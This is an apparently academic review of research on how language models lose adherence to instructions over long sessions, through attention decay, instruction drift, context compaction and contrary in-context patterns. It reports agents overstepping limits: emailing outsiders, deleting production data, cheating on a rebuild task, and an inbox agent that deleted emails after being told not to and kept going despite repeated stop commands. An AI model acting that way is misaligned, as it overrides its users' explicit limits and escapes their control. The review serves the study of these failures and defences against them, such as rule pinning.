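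In tests of two small models on two question-answering datasets, the correction raised accuracy by 6 to 15 points when the document containing the answer was in the middle. This suggests that the models could often identify the right document but gave too much weight to others. The method needs access to the model's internals and extra computation for every document position. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) instead estimates the bias from the documents already in the prompt, but, as its title indicates, this wasn't enough to sort them reliably by attention in a single pass.

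Calibration may help less with a standing rule than with a document that answers a question. It removes the disadvantage of a poor position, but how much the model attends to the text still depends on its content. If the model finds little connection between a request to reply to Dana and the rule about outsiders, calibration may not increase its attention to the rule much.

Removing attention sinks doesn't reliably make a model use its context more evenly. When Salvatore and colleagues disabled the layers with strong sinks, GPT-2 models no longer recalled the start and end of a list better than the middle, but their recall got worse across the whole list. In Rizwan and colleagues' experiments with models of about a million parameters, sink size and positional bias changed independently. Gating also failed to reproduce its published effect at that scale, so these experiments are a weak guide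 to large models, but they do show that a smaller sink needn't mean more even use of the context.

### From influence to compliance

Almost all current language models use causal masking and residual connections, so these can't explain why some models have a deep dip and others hardly any. Salvatore and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Llama can differ in this way even after the same training. Rollout can describe such differences through λ and A, but λ must be measured in each trained model. It doesn't predict a new model's behaviour from its design or identify which features of the training data caused the difference.

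The theories also concern how much tokens influence the prediction, not whether it is accurate. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between their profiles and retrieval failures for future work. Their measures record how much a token affects the prediction but not in which direction, so a rule against emailing outsiders could strongly influence the recipient's address without making the right address more likely. The profiles are also averages over ordinary text, in which most tokens aren't instructions, and the longest contexts in these tests were about 2,000 tokens.

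An average profile can also hide the effect of a rule's surroundings. When Chowdhury joined excerpts from different documents, influence peaked sharply at the boundaries between them in the pretrained model but not in the untrained one. A clearly separated rule in the middle of a context might therefore have more influence than its position suggests, although the experiment didn't test instructions. A fall in attention weight could cause rules to lose force in long conversations, as is commonly claimed, but only a change in behaviour can establish that a rule has lost its effect.

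## How adherence changes over a long session

Many language models follow an instruction less reliably as a conversation goes on, even though the instruction remains unchanged in the context. Researchers call this instruction drift. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which instructions are most affected and whether the decline eventually stops.

### Early experiments

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." Afterwards, they replaced the partner's message in each round (one message from each side) with a test question and scored the reply with a short program. In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, compliance with the system prompt fell markedly within eight rounds. The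 copy under test also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen, by picking up the style of the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues tracked how much of one attention head's weight went to the system prompt in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. This share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next reply. If the head had spread its weight evenly over the context, the share would have fallen with every token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest that the other speaker's text displaces the prompt more than the model's own text, which tends to stay close to what the prompt contains. The coding agents McMillan studied became less compliant while working on a single request, but their context kept receiving tool results, which the model did not write.

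Li and colleagues proposed this "attention decay" as the cause of drift, but acknowledged that they had only shown the two occurring together. The measurements come from one attention head in 12 conversations.

The researchers also tried to reverse the decay in attention to the system prompt. Their method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest to match. With k = 0.5, a prompt whose share had fallen to 4% would get 20%. This reduced drift in LLaMA2-chat-70B but also lowered its accuracy somewhat on a general knowledge test. When the methods were compared at the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better later on. The improvement doesn't prove that attention decay causes drift, because giving an instruction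 more weight could strengthen its effect even if something else had weakened it.

### Fifty turns

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested "verifiable" instructions in longer conversations, meaning rules that a checker can mark as followed or broken. They wrote 28 rules from ten templates. Some concern style, such as answering in bullet points or starting each reply with a given word. Others imitate security and safety rules, mostly by banning a word or letter.

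The rule appears in the first user message, with no system prompt. The researchers then pad the conversation to as many as 50 turns with ready-made pairs of user messages and replies. They can edit these replies to obey or break the rule, which affects whether the model complies. They score only the model's answer to one final question. Half of the final questions invite a violation, for example by asking what colour grass is when the rule bans the word "green".

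Robinette and colleagues compared six remedies in conversations where every padded reply obeyed the rule except one, five turns before the end. From that point on, they applied a remedy whenever they detected a violation. The table shows average compliance over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns.

| Remedy after a violation | Gemma 7B | Gemma2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 46.4% |
| Repeat the rule | 63.3% | 77.6% |
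| Explain the violation and repeat the rule | 63.1% | 77.0% |
| Replace the bad reply with a corrected one | 63.6% | 52.4% |
| Explain, show a corrected reply and repeat the rule | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Summarise the conversation, then restate the rule | 61.0% | 79.4% |
| Reserve a share of attention for the rule | 41.0% | 83.1% |

With no remedy applied, Gemma2's compliance fell from 74% at 10 turns to 34% at 25 and 32% at 50, even though the 50-turn conversations averaged under 5,000 tokens. Compliance did not decline in the smaller Gemma 7B, where it stayed between 55% and 58%.

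The last remedy in the table changes the model itself. It computes attention separately over the rule and over everything else, then combines the two results:

output = 0.6 × (result from the rule) + 0.4 × (result from the rest).

The rule's contribution keeps the same weight however long the conversation gets. Keeping this weight constant gave Gemma2 the paper's largest gain, 37 points or a relative improvement of 79%, but it made Gemma 7B worse, mainly because that model often avoided answering the question. Repeating the rule achieved 31 of Gemma2's 37 points without access to the model's internals. Correcting the transcript without repeating the rule gained only 6 points, so most of the benefit for Gemma2 seems to come from having the rule's text near the end of the conversation again.

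More explanation did not always improve compliance. The remedy that combined an explanation, a corrected reply and the rule lowered Gemma 7B's compliance with the security and safety rules. Robinette and colleagues attribute this to repetition of the forbidden words.

Newer models also become less likely to follow instructions as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with rules taken from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns. It kept only rules that small test models broke at least 70% of the time when the rules were unstated, so models are unlikely to follow them by default. With a single rule in the first message, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%.

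Some of the average decline could come from missing text, because the researchers' software discarded the oldest messages when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. Missing text can't explain all of the decline, because accuracy fell by 27% in a test where every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns, although this test also varied the number of rules.

In another test, the user replaced the rule with a new one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, then often fell faster than it had at the start. A long conversation therefore doesn't prevent a model from following a new rule. The amount of text after the rule seems to matter more, although this doesn't explain why accuracy often fell faster after a replacement.

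### Prohibitions and requirements

Average adherence can hide large differences between rules. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that models become less likely to obey prohibitions over a session but keep obeying requirements. This would matter for safety because rules such as "never reveal a password" are prohibitions.

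The study covers 12 models and 4,416 trials of a simulated task in which an agent investigates a fault in a web application. In the second turn, the user tells the agent to read a policy file containing eight formatting rules, three of them requirements and five prohibitions. At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, the user asks for a detailed incident report, and a program checks the report against each rule.

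Gamage ran the task in three versions, or arms. In the control arm, the agent had only the three tools it needed. The second arm added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, to crowd the context. The third added descriptions of roughly similar length with no cloud or security content, to separate the effect of length from that of content.

Only four models have results for each rule. Gemma 4 31B obeyed every rule in every trial of the control arm. The table shows the other three models' compliance at turns 5 and 25 in that arm, and each figure is based on 30 trials.

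| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
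| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |

The paper's main example is Mistral Large 3, whose compliance with the ban on bullet points had fallen to 33% by turn 16, while it included the incident number every time. The paper describes this as a fall in compliance with prohibitions in general, but the figure is for one rule, and three of Mistral's five prohibitions still held in at least 87% of trials at turn 25. Qwen broke one of the requirements more often than not throughout.

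The difference may arise because following a requirement leaves examples in the transcript. Each reply that begins with "STATUS:" gives the model another example to follow, even if it makes little use of the original rule. A reply without bullet points doesn't show that they are banned, but a reply that includes one becomes an example of breaking the rule.

Gamage thinks the examples that accumulate in the transcript may help models keep following requirements, but considers weakening attention to the policy file the main reason they follow the prohibitions less over time. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Gamage notes that Nemotron and Mistral sometimes broke requirements early in the session, and treats this as evidence against the explanation from examples. But Nemotron's compliance with all three requirements rose between turns 5 and 25, as expected if accumulating examples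 help. Neither explanation fits Qwen's trouble with the audit tag well, since the tag is as visible in the transcript as the word "STATUS:".

The evidence for attention as the cause is also indirect. Gamage couldn't measure attention because commercial interfaces don't expose it, and the third arm gives little support to the idea that length alone stops a model from attending to a rule. That arm tested only two models. The content of the cloud-tool descriptions accounted for 62% of the extra failures they caused in Gemini 2.5 Flash and all of them in Llama 3.3 70B. Length accounted for the remaining 38% in Gemini. Text that looks relevant may compete with a rule more strongly than neutral text, but nobody ran this comparison on the models whose compliance with prohibitions declined most.

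Other experiments found the opposite pattern, with compliance falling more for requirements than for prohibitions. Between 10 and 50 turns, Gemma2's compliance with Robinette and colleagues' style rules, nearly all requirements, fell from 84% to 2%. Its compliance with their security and safety rules, nearly all prohibitions, fell only from 65% to 58%. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models an extra task alongside a formatting rule and found a similar pattern within single replies. Compliance stayed at or near 100% for bans on particular words but fell by as much as 50 points for a rule to end on a set phrase. Mittal used only six prompts for each type of rule, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that Qwen may have missed the audit tag because the tag was due at the end of a long report.

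A rule's grammatical form may matter less than how strongly the model tends to do what the rule forbids. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this tendency in Qwen2.5-7B as P₀, the probability that the model would produce a particular word without an instruction. After adding an instruction not to use the word, Rana fitted the probability of a violation as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀)).

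This gives about 5% when the model would almost never have used the word and about 45% when it almost certainly would have. Bullet points are a natural way to organise an incident report, while the word "however" is easy to do without. Rana's experiment suggests why one prohibition might fail while another appears to hold, although it doesn't concern long sessions.

Gamage did not test the models without the rules, so the high compliance rates for some prohibitions may partly reflect what the models would have done anyway. The same may be true of Robinette and colleagues' banned words, since an answer about gene therapy is unlikely to contain "green" even if the word were allowed.

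Gamage's study has two further limitations as evidence about security. Gamage presents the rules as stand-ins for instructions in a system prompt, but the agent received them through a file. Lee and colleagues' agents broke a rule far more often when it appeared in an internal document than when the user stated it. Gamage also chose arbitrary rules, to avoid anything the models had learned in safety training, and acknowledges that the study did not test whether adherence to real security rules declines.

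### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing throughout a conversation. They don't count broken rules. At each turn t, they compare the test model's probabilities for the next token, qₜ, with those of a reference model, pₜ, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) ln[qₜ(y) / pₜ(y)],

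where the sum covers every possible token y. If the models agree exactly, D is zero. If only two tokens are possible, and the test model gives each 50% while the reference gives them 90% and 10%, D is about 0.51. The reference was GPT-4.1, with the original goal and the whole conversation in its context.

They then describe how divergence changes from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ.

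Here g is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence; η is random variation; and δ is the effect of any reminder. If g is positive when divergence is low and negative when it is high, divergence tends to return to an equilibrium level D*. The researchers estimated D* by fitting the change at each turn as a + bDₜ plus noise. The expected change is zero at D* = −a/b. In this linear model, reminders with an average effect of δ lower the equilibrium by δ/|b|.

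One study used two kinds of conversation. In one, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while the user pushed for a more casual style. In the other, models played customers dealing with a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated in both but didn't steadily increase.

This is evidence against rapid, unlimited drift over a short conversation, but not for a force that pulls the model back. If divergence were a constant plus independent noise at each turn, an unusually high value would still tend to be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope b would be about −1. Without reminders, the fitted slopes were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. One fit with reminders had a slope of −2.44, which doesn't describe a stable equilibrium, because each deviation from D* would be 1.44 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction.

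The results for reminders are also mixed. In the customer conversations, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model rated how well the simulated customers kept to their roles, and its scores rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. In the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium with reminders fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version.

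The rewriting conversations lasted only eight turns, so a slow decline would have been hard to see. Divergence from GPT-4.1 is also an imperfect measure of disobedience, because a model can word its answer differently and still follow every rule. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) offers some evidence that compliance itself levels off. It reports that adherence to a brief plateaued after the second turn when the user applied pressure, although models able to restate their constraints could still violate them.

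Adherence keeps declining in longer experiments. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. After every four messages, a panel of models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages. It dropped by roughly 8 points between the first two ratings, then by about 2.4 points per rating, and was still falling at the end.

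Leins and colleagues suggest that the type of conversation may explain part of the difference. A customer-service conversation keeps returning to the customer's goal, whereas a friend's questions about school don't mention the student's symptoms again. The email agent's rule about outsiders resembles the second case.

### When and how to remind the model

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before compliance falls to 50%, or about every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. Gamage didn't test this schedule, and an operator is unlikely to want compliance with a rule against leaking email to fall close to 50% before restating it.

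Leins and colleagues compared the timing and content of reminders in 1,200 conversations. Some reminders followed a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. Others appeared only when the rating had moved more than about 4 points from its initial value. Each reminder contained either a two-sentence instruction to stay in character, the full description of the character, or specific advice on what to correct, which another model wrote after comparing the student's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

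| Reminder | Timing | Final rating | Decline per rating | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.6 | 2.39 | None |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

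The decline in the table is measured from the second rating, because no reminder could take effect earlier. Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders when the content was the same. By the time the software detects drift, the model has already changed its behaviour. Even with specific instructions, the average rating fell by nearly 8 points over the conversation, and about 6 of those points were lost before the first reminder could take effect, which is a reason to start reminders earlier.

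The effect of a reminder was also brief. The software removed each one after the model's next reply. With the fixed schedule, ratings changed by less than a point on average across intervals that contained a reminder and fell by about 5 points across those without one. The second figure includes the steep initial decline, so it exaggerates the contrast. Leaving reminders in the transcript might prolong their effect, but it would fill the context with repeated text.

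The apparent advantage of specific instructions may have other explanations. The same 18 symptoms guided these instructions and determined the final score, so the model may have learned what the raters were looking for without playing the character better in other respects. The researchers also never tested specific instructions on a fixed schedule, and these instructions drew on information that the other reminders didn't contain.

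Reminders can interfere with the task itself. In Mittal's experiments, a prominent formatting rule with a closing reminder raised compliance to 90–100%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 6 to 10 points lower than with no formatting rule. The gain in compliance is hard to attribute to the reminder alone, because the prompts with reminders left out a writing task that the others included.

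For the email agent, a specific reminder might be that the current draft is going to an address outside the company. Software that could write that reminder reliably could use the same information to block the email.

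## When summarising the conversation removes the rule

In instruction drift, a rule has less effect over time even though its text stays in the context. Compaction can remove the text itself. The model then no longer has the rule, although the person who wrote it may still see it on the screen.

### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure for summarising an agent's conversation. The software that runs the agent counts the tokens in its context. When they reach a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the context window, the software prompts the model to summarise the work so far. It then discards the old messages and starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

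Products differ in what else they carry over. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep the most recent turns word for word and write their own prompt for the summary. Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file after compaction and rereads up to five recently modified files, according to Anthropic's documentation. Rules that apply only to certain files enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, so they are summarised with everything else.

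Suppose the email agent's summary records that the delivery schedule is finished and that a contract still has to go to an outside lawyer, but omits the rule against emailing outsiders. The agent then sends the contract. The employee who typed the rule on Monday can scroll up, find it and conclude that the agent ignored it, when the rule was no longer in the agent's input. To find out whether the rule was ignored or missing, an engineer has to read the text the model received at that step, which may differ from the conversation on the screen. A recall probe can also help, as long as the question doesn't contain the rule, because a model can't restate a rule that is missing from its context.

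### What happens without the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each simulated session introduced a rule outside the system prompt, continued with routine work, and ended with a request that the rule prohibited. The nine rules included the email agent's rule against writing to anyone outside the company. A program checked the agent's final action, for example by reading the recipient's address. Chen ran every task three times with each of seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions.

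No model broke the rule when it was fully visible. The models took the prohibited action in 47% of sessions without the rule and in 30% after compaction, so compaction cut the rule's average effect from 47 percentage points to 17. The models differed widely, as the table shows. Each model's figures come from 27 sessions per condition.

| Model | Violations with no rule | Violations after compaction |
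|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |

DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending request look like an ordinary unfinished task. But DeepSeek's figures amount to 16 violations after compaction and 10 with no rule, a difference that chance could easily produce.

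The average combines summaries that kept the rule with summaries that dropped it. For five of the models, Chen had another language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Those totals include sessions in which an attacker tried to influence the summary. When three other models judged 81 compaction sessions by majority vote, the figures were 0% and 40%. One of the three labelled every summary as missing the rule, so the exact counts are uncertain. Still, 40% is close to the 47% that Chen measured with no rule, as we would expect if deleting a rule returns a model to its behaviour without it.

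A summary changes much more than one rule, so Chen also tested the effect of losing the rule alone. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. Adding the rule back to the same summary reduced violations to zero. The test covered one model and a fairly short context, but it is the most direct evidence that the missing text causes the violations.

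Chen then tested the five company-specific rules with one model writing the summary and another acting on it. Each figure below comes from 15 sessions.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's summaries kept violations low whichever model acted on them, but GLM itself broke the rules about half the time when it worked from another model's summary. Its clean record in the main experiment therefore came from how it summarised. The acting model also matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, violations ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted, presumably because some models are more cautious than others when they have no rule. Chen therefore overstates the result in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. An operator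 who uses a cheaper model to write summaries has to test the two models together.

The 30% figure also reflects harsh compression, because Chen deliberately set a tight word limit. At 300 words, rules survived 88% of the time and agents broke them in 7% of sessions. At 15 words, survival fell to 23% and violations rose to 28%. Products that allow longer summaries may do better, but existing software doesn't guarantee it. With the summariser from LangMem, a library that manages agents' memory, GLM broke the rules in 14 of 20 sessions.

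### Which rules disappear

Whether compaction affects a rule can depend on where the operator puts it. Chen delivered the same policies to three models through four channels and measured how much compaction raised violations. Violations did not increase for policies in the system message, but they rose by 50 points for instructions from the user, 45 for entries in the agent's memory and 33 for tool results.

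In this channel test, the software copied the system message into the fresh context and left the rest to the summariser, so the result doesn't show that models give system messages more weight. Other text also survives if the software reloads it. Claude Code's main instruction file, for example, reaches the model as a user message, but the software reloads it after each compaction. The software has no stored copy of a rule typed into the chat to reload unless someone saves the rule to such a file.

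Summaries can omit rules even when the summariser is told to keep them. Salle and colleagues asked coding agents to rebuild an existing program from scratch, with three rules in the first user message. The rules prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. The summary prompt included a request for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

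Losses can accumulate because each summary draws on the previous one and a dropped rule is not restored. But part of the rise in omissions may come from differences in which models produced the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The GPT models also compacted far more often than Claude when the threshold was low, so they probably produced most of the late summaries.

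Salle and colleagues found that the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, so the agents did not start cheating because they had lost the rules against it. They suggest that cheating may even lead to the loss of the rules, because an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

Test scores did not reveal the loss: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. One explanation is that a coding agent can recover much of what it needs by rereading its own files, which show what it has built but not what someone told it to avoid. Data from real coding sessions fit this explanation. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions from 44 sessions between people and Claude Code and checked whether the next summary preserved them. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the requests for features, 35.9% of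 the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to change. Overall, they kept 81% of the instructions, or about 75% according to a second judge.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report much heavier losses. They studied "side constraints", meaning a user's conditions on how to do a task, such as showing a draft before sending any email. They inserted one constraint into a conversation of about 100,000 tokens and tried several ways of shortening the conversation. On average, the constraint survived only 17% of the time. Two methods that didn't write summaries, including one that kept only the last five turns, almost never preserved it.

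Many of those conversations were artificial, however. The researchers built the chat conversations by joining an average of 128 separate exchanges on similar topics, so a summariser might have treated a constraint from the first exchange as no longer relevant. Their second test didn't have this problem. It used 126 constraints that people had written in bug reports, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. This may be so far from the 81% in the Claude Code sessions because Wang and colleagues mostly used small or older open models to write the summaries. The two studies agree more closely on which kind of rule is most at risk. Instructions about process were kept least often with every method Wang and colleagues tested.

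A constraint near the end of the conversation was usually more likely to survive the summary than one at the start, where standing rules tend to appear. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the request for a summary coming immediately after the last message. Constraints at the start did not have the advantage that early text has in some look-up tests. Stronger wording helped somewhat. In conversations with many tool calls, one summariser kept 9% of plainly worded constraints and 24% of those marked as important and applying for the rest of the session.

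### Company rules and trained-in norms

The harm from losing a rule depends on what the model would do without it. Chen's nine tasks included five company-specific rules and four norms that models often follow without being told. The table shows how much compaction raised violations of each, averaged over the seven models.

| Rule | Type | Rise in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Company | 67 points |
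| Email nobody outside the company | Company | 62 points |
| Don't send status reports by email | Company | 43 points |
| Spend no more than $100 | Company | 43 points |
| Work only in one cloud region | Company | 33 points |
| Don't delete production data | Norm | 14 points |
| Don't read private access keys | Norm | 10 points |
| Don't reveal a customer's social security number | Norm | 0 points |
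| Don't switch off audit logs | Norm | 0 points |

The average rise was 50 points for the company rules and 6 for the norms. A model can follow a trained-in norm without the text of a rule, so the smaller rise needn't mean that the summaries preserved the norms more often. But a model couldn't learn from training that one company allows purchases of $90 and forbids purchases of $110. Chen points out that safety tests mostly cover the trained-in norms, which may be why this kind of failure attracted little notice. The difference also matters when an operator decides which safety rules to leave to a prompt.

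### The inbox case

The best-known incident attributed to compaction involved Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she also told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshots show it running commands to clear out old messages while she told it to stop three times in three minutes. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

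Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same procedure had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Her explanation fits that contrast but remains an inference, because the published accounts reproduce the agent's commands but not the summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing.

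A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed to the deletions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes another of her replies, in which she said she had deleted all such instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. Compaction can't explain why the deletions continued after she told the agent to stop, because she sent those messages while it was working. The software may have held them back until the agent finished, or the model may have received them and carried on.

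The agent's apology is poor evidence against Yue's account. According to Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question restated the instruction, so the agent could have given this answer even if the rule was not in its context when the deletions began.

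Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and the summary prompt they link to the incident. They ran 100 sessions with an instruction like Yue's, compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens, and then sent a neutral message such as "continue". No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails without permission in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%).

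Comparing behaviour before and after compaction isn't quite fair, because the prompt to continue came only afterwards. The comparison between summaries avoids that problem. The recreation can't establish what happened in Yue's inbox, but it shows that the mechanism she proposed can produce the same result without any instruction to be proactive.

### Keeping the rule in the context

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, preserves the rules even if the summariser omits them. The agent's software copies the rules into a protected store, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context contains them. The pinned rules took up about 47 tokens, and violations after ordinary compaction fell from 30% to zero across the seven models. Pinning still worked when the relevant rule was among 15 irrelevant ones.

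A pinned rule could also make agents refuse too much, so Chen tested permitted versions of the same actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the limit. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of them, compared with 90% for agents with the rule in an ordinary, uncompacted context.

Pinning requires someone to identify the rules first. An operator can list company policies in advance, but users add conditions as they go. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and copy any constraint into a separate register, which the software attached to the summary. The register captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. In a test with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, attaching the register raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Rewriting the summary prompt to ask specifically for constraints preserved fewer than 40%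 of them in the chat conversations.

The register reads only what users write, so it would miss a policy that the agent found in a document. Chen's method needs a rule that someone can quote, so it cannot copy an expectation that people never put into words. Any store of rules must also be updated when a user changes or withdraws one.

Restoring a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will obey it. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 inbox sessions, down from 30. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam. Restating the rule didn't correct the summary, so the agent was left with a task that conflicted with the rule.

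## When the conversation's own pattern outweighs the instruction

A model can follow the examples in its context instead of a rule that came before them, even when the rule is still there word for word. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their context without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a model given three English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate a fourth. The model's own earlier replies can also act as examples, including replies that break a rule.

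Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found such carry-over in real chat logs. One user asked for code that used one method of analysing data, then asked for a different method. With the earlier reply in the context, the model copied a setting from the old code into the new and introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was left out. No instruction in that conversation ruled out the old setting, so the case doesn't show what happens when a pattern contradicts an explicit rule.

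### Up to fifty contrary replies

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts between an instruction and the conversation's pattern. In one version, the first user message is an instruction to answer every question with "USA", but the assistant answers "EU" in each turn that follows. The researchers wrote these contrary turns themselves, using between 1 and 50 per conversation. They then asked a new question and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern. They tested 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions at each.

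Five of the instructions asked for a fixed word or sentence. Another eight asked for varied replies, such as a Russian translation of each question when the transcript contained French translations, or JavaScript code when it contained Python. The table shows each model's average compliance over all lengths and its crossover, the first length tested at which compliance was 50% or lower.

| Model | Fixed replies: average | Fixed replies: crossover | Varied replies: average | Varied replies: crossover |
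|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | None by 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
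| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

These figures come from the paper's main results table, but its text and tables disagree in places. According to the text, six models are above 50% after three contrary turns with fixed replies, but according to the crossovers in the table, only four are. GPT-5.2's average for fixed replies is 10% in the main table and 17% in another.

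The median crossover was two contrary turns for fixed replies and six for varied ones. Half of the lengths tested were eight turns or fewer, so the averages mostly describe short conversations. Scores on standard tests of scientific knowledge and instruction following did not predict how well a model kept following the instruction when the replies were fixed.

The two Llama models are the clear exception. Llama 3.3 still followed the instruction in 95% of trials after 50 contrary turns with fixed replies. Camassa and Shiller suggest, among other possibilities, that Meta put more emphasis on system prompts in training. But that doesn't explain much, because the instruction was in a user message and the system prompt contained only a generic line about being a helpful assistant.

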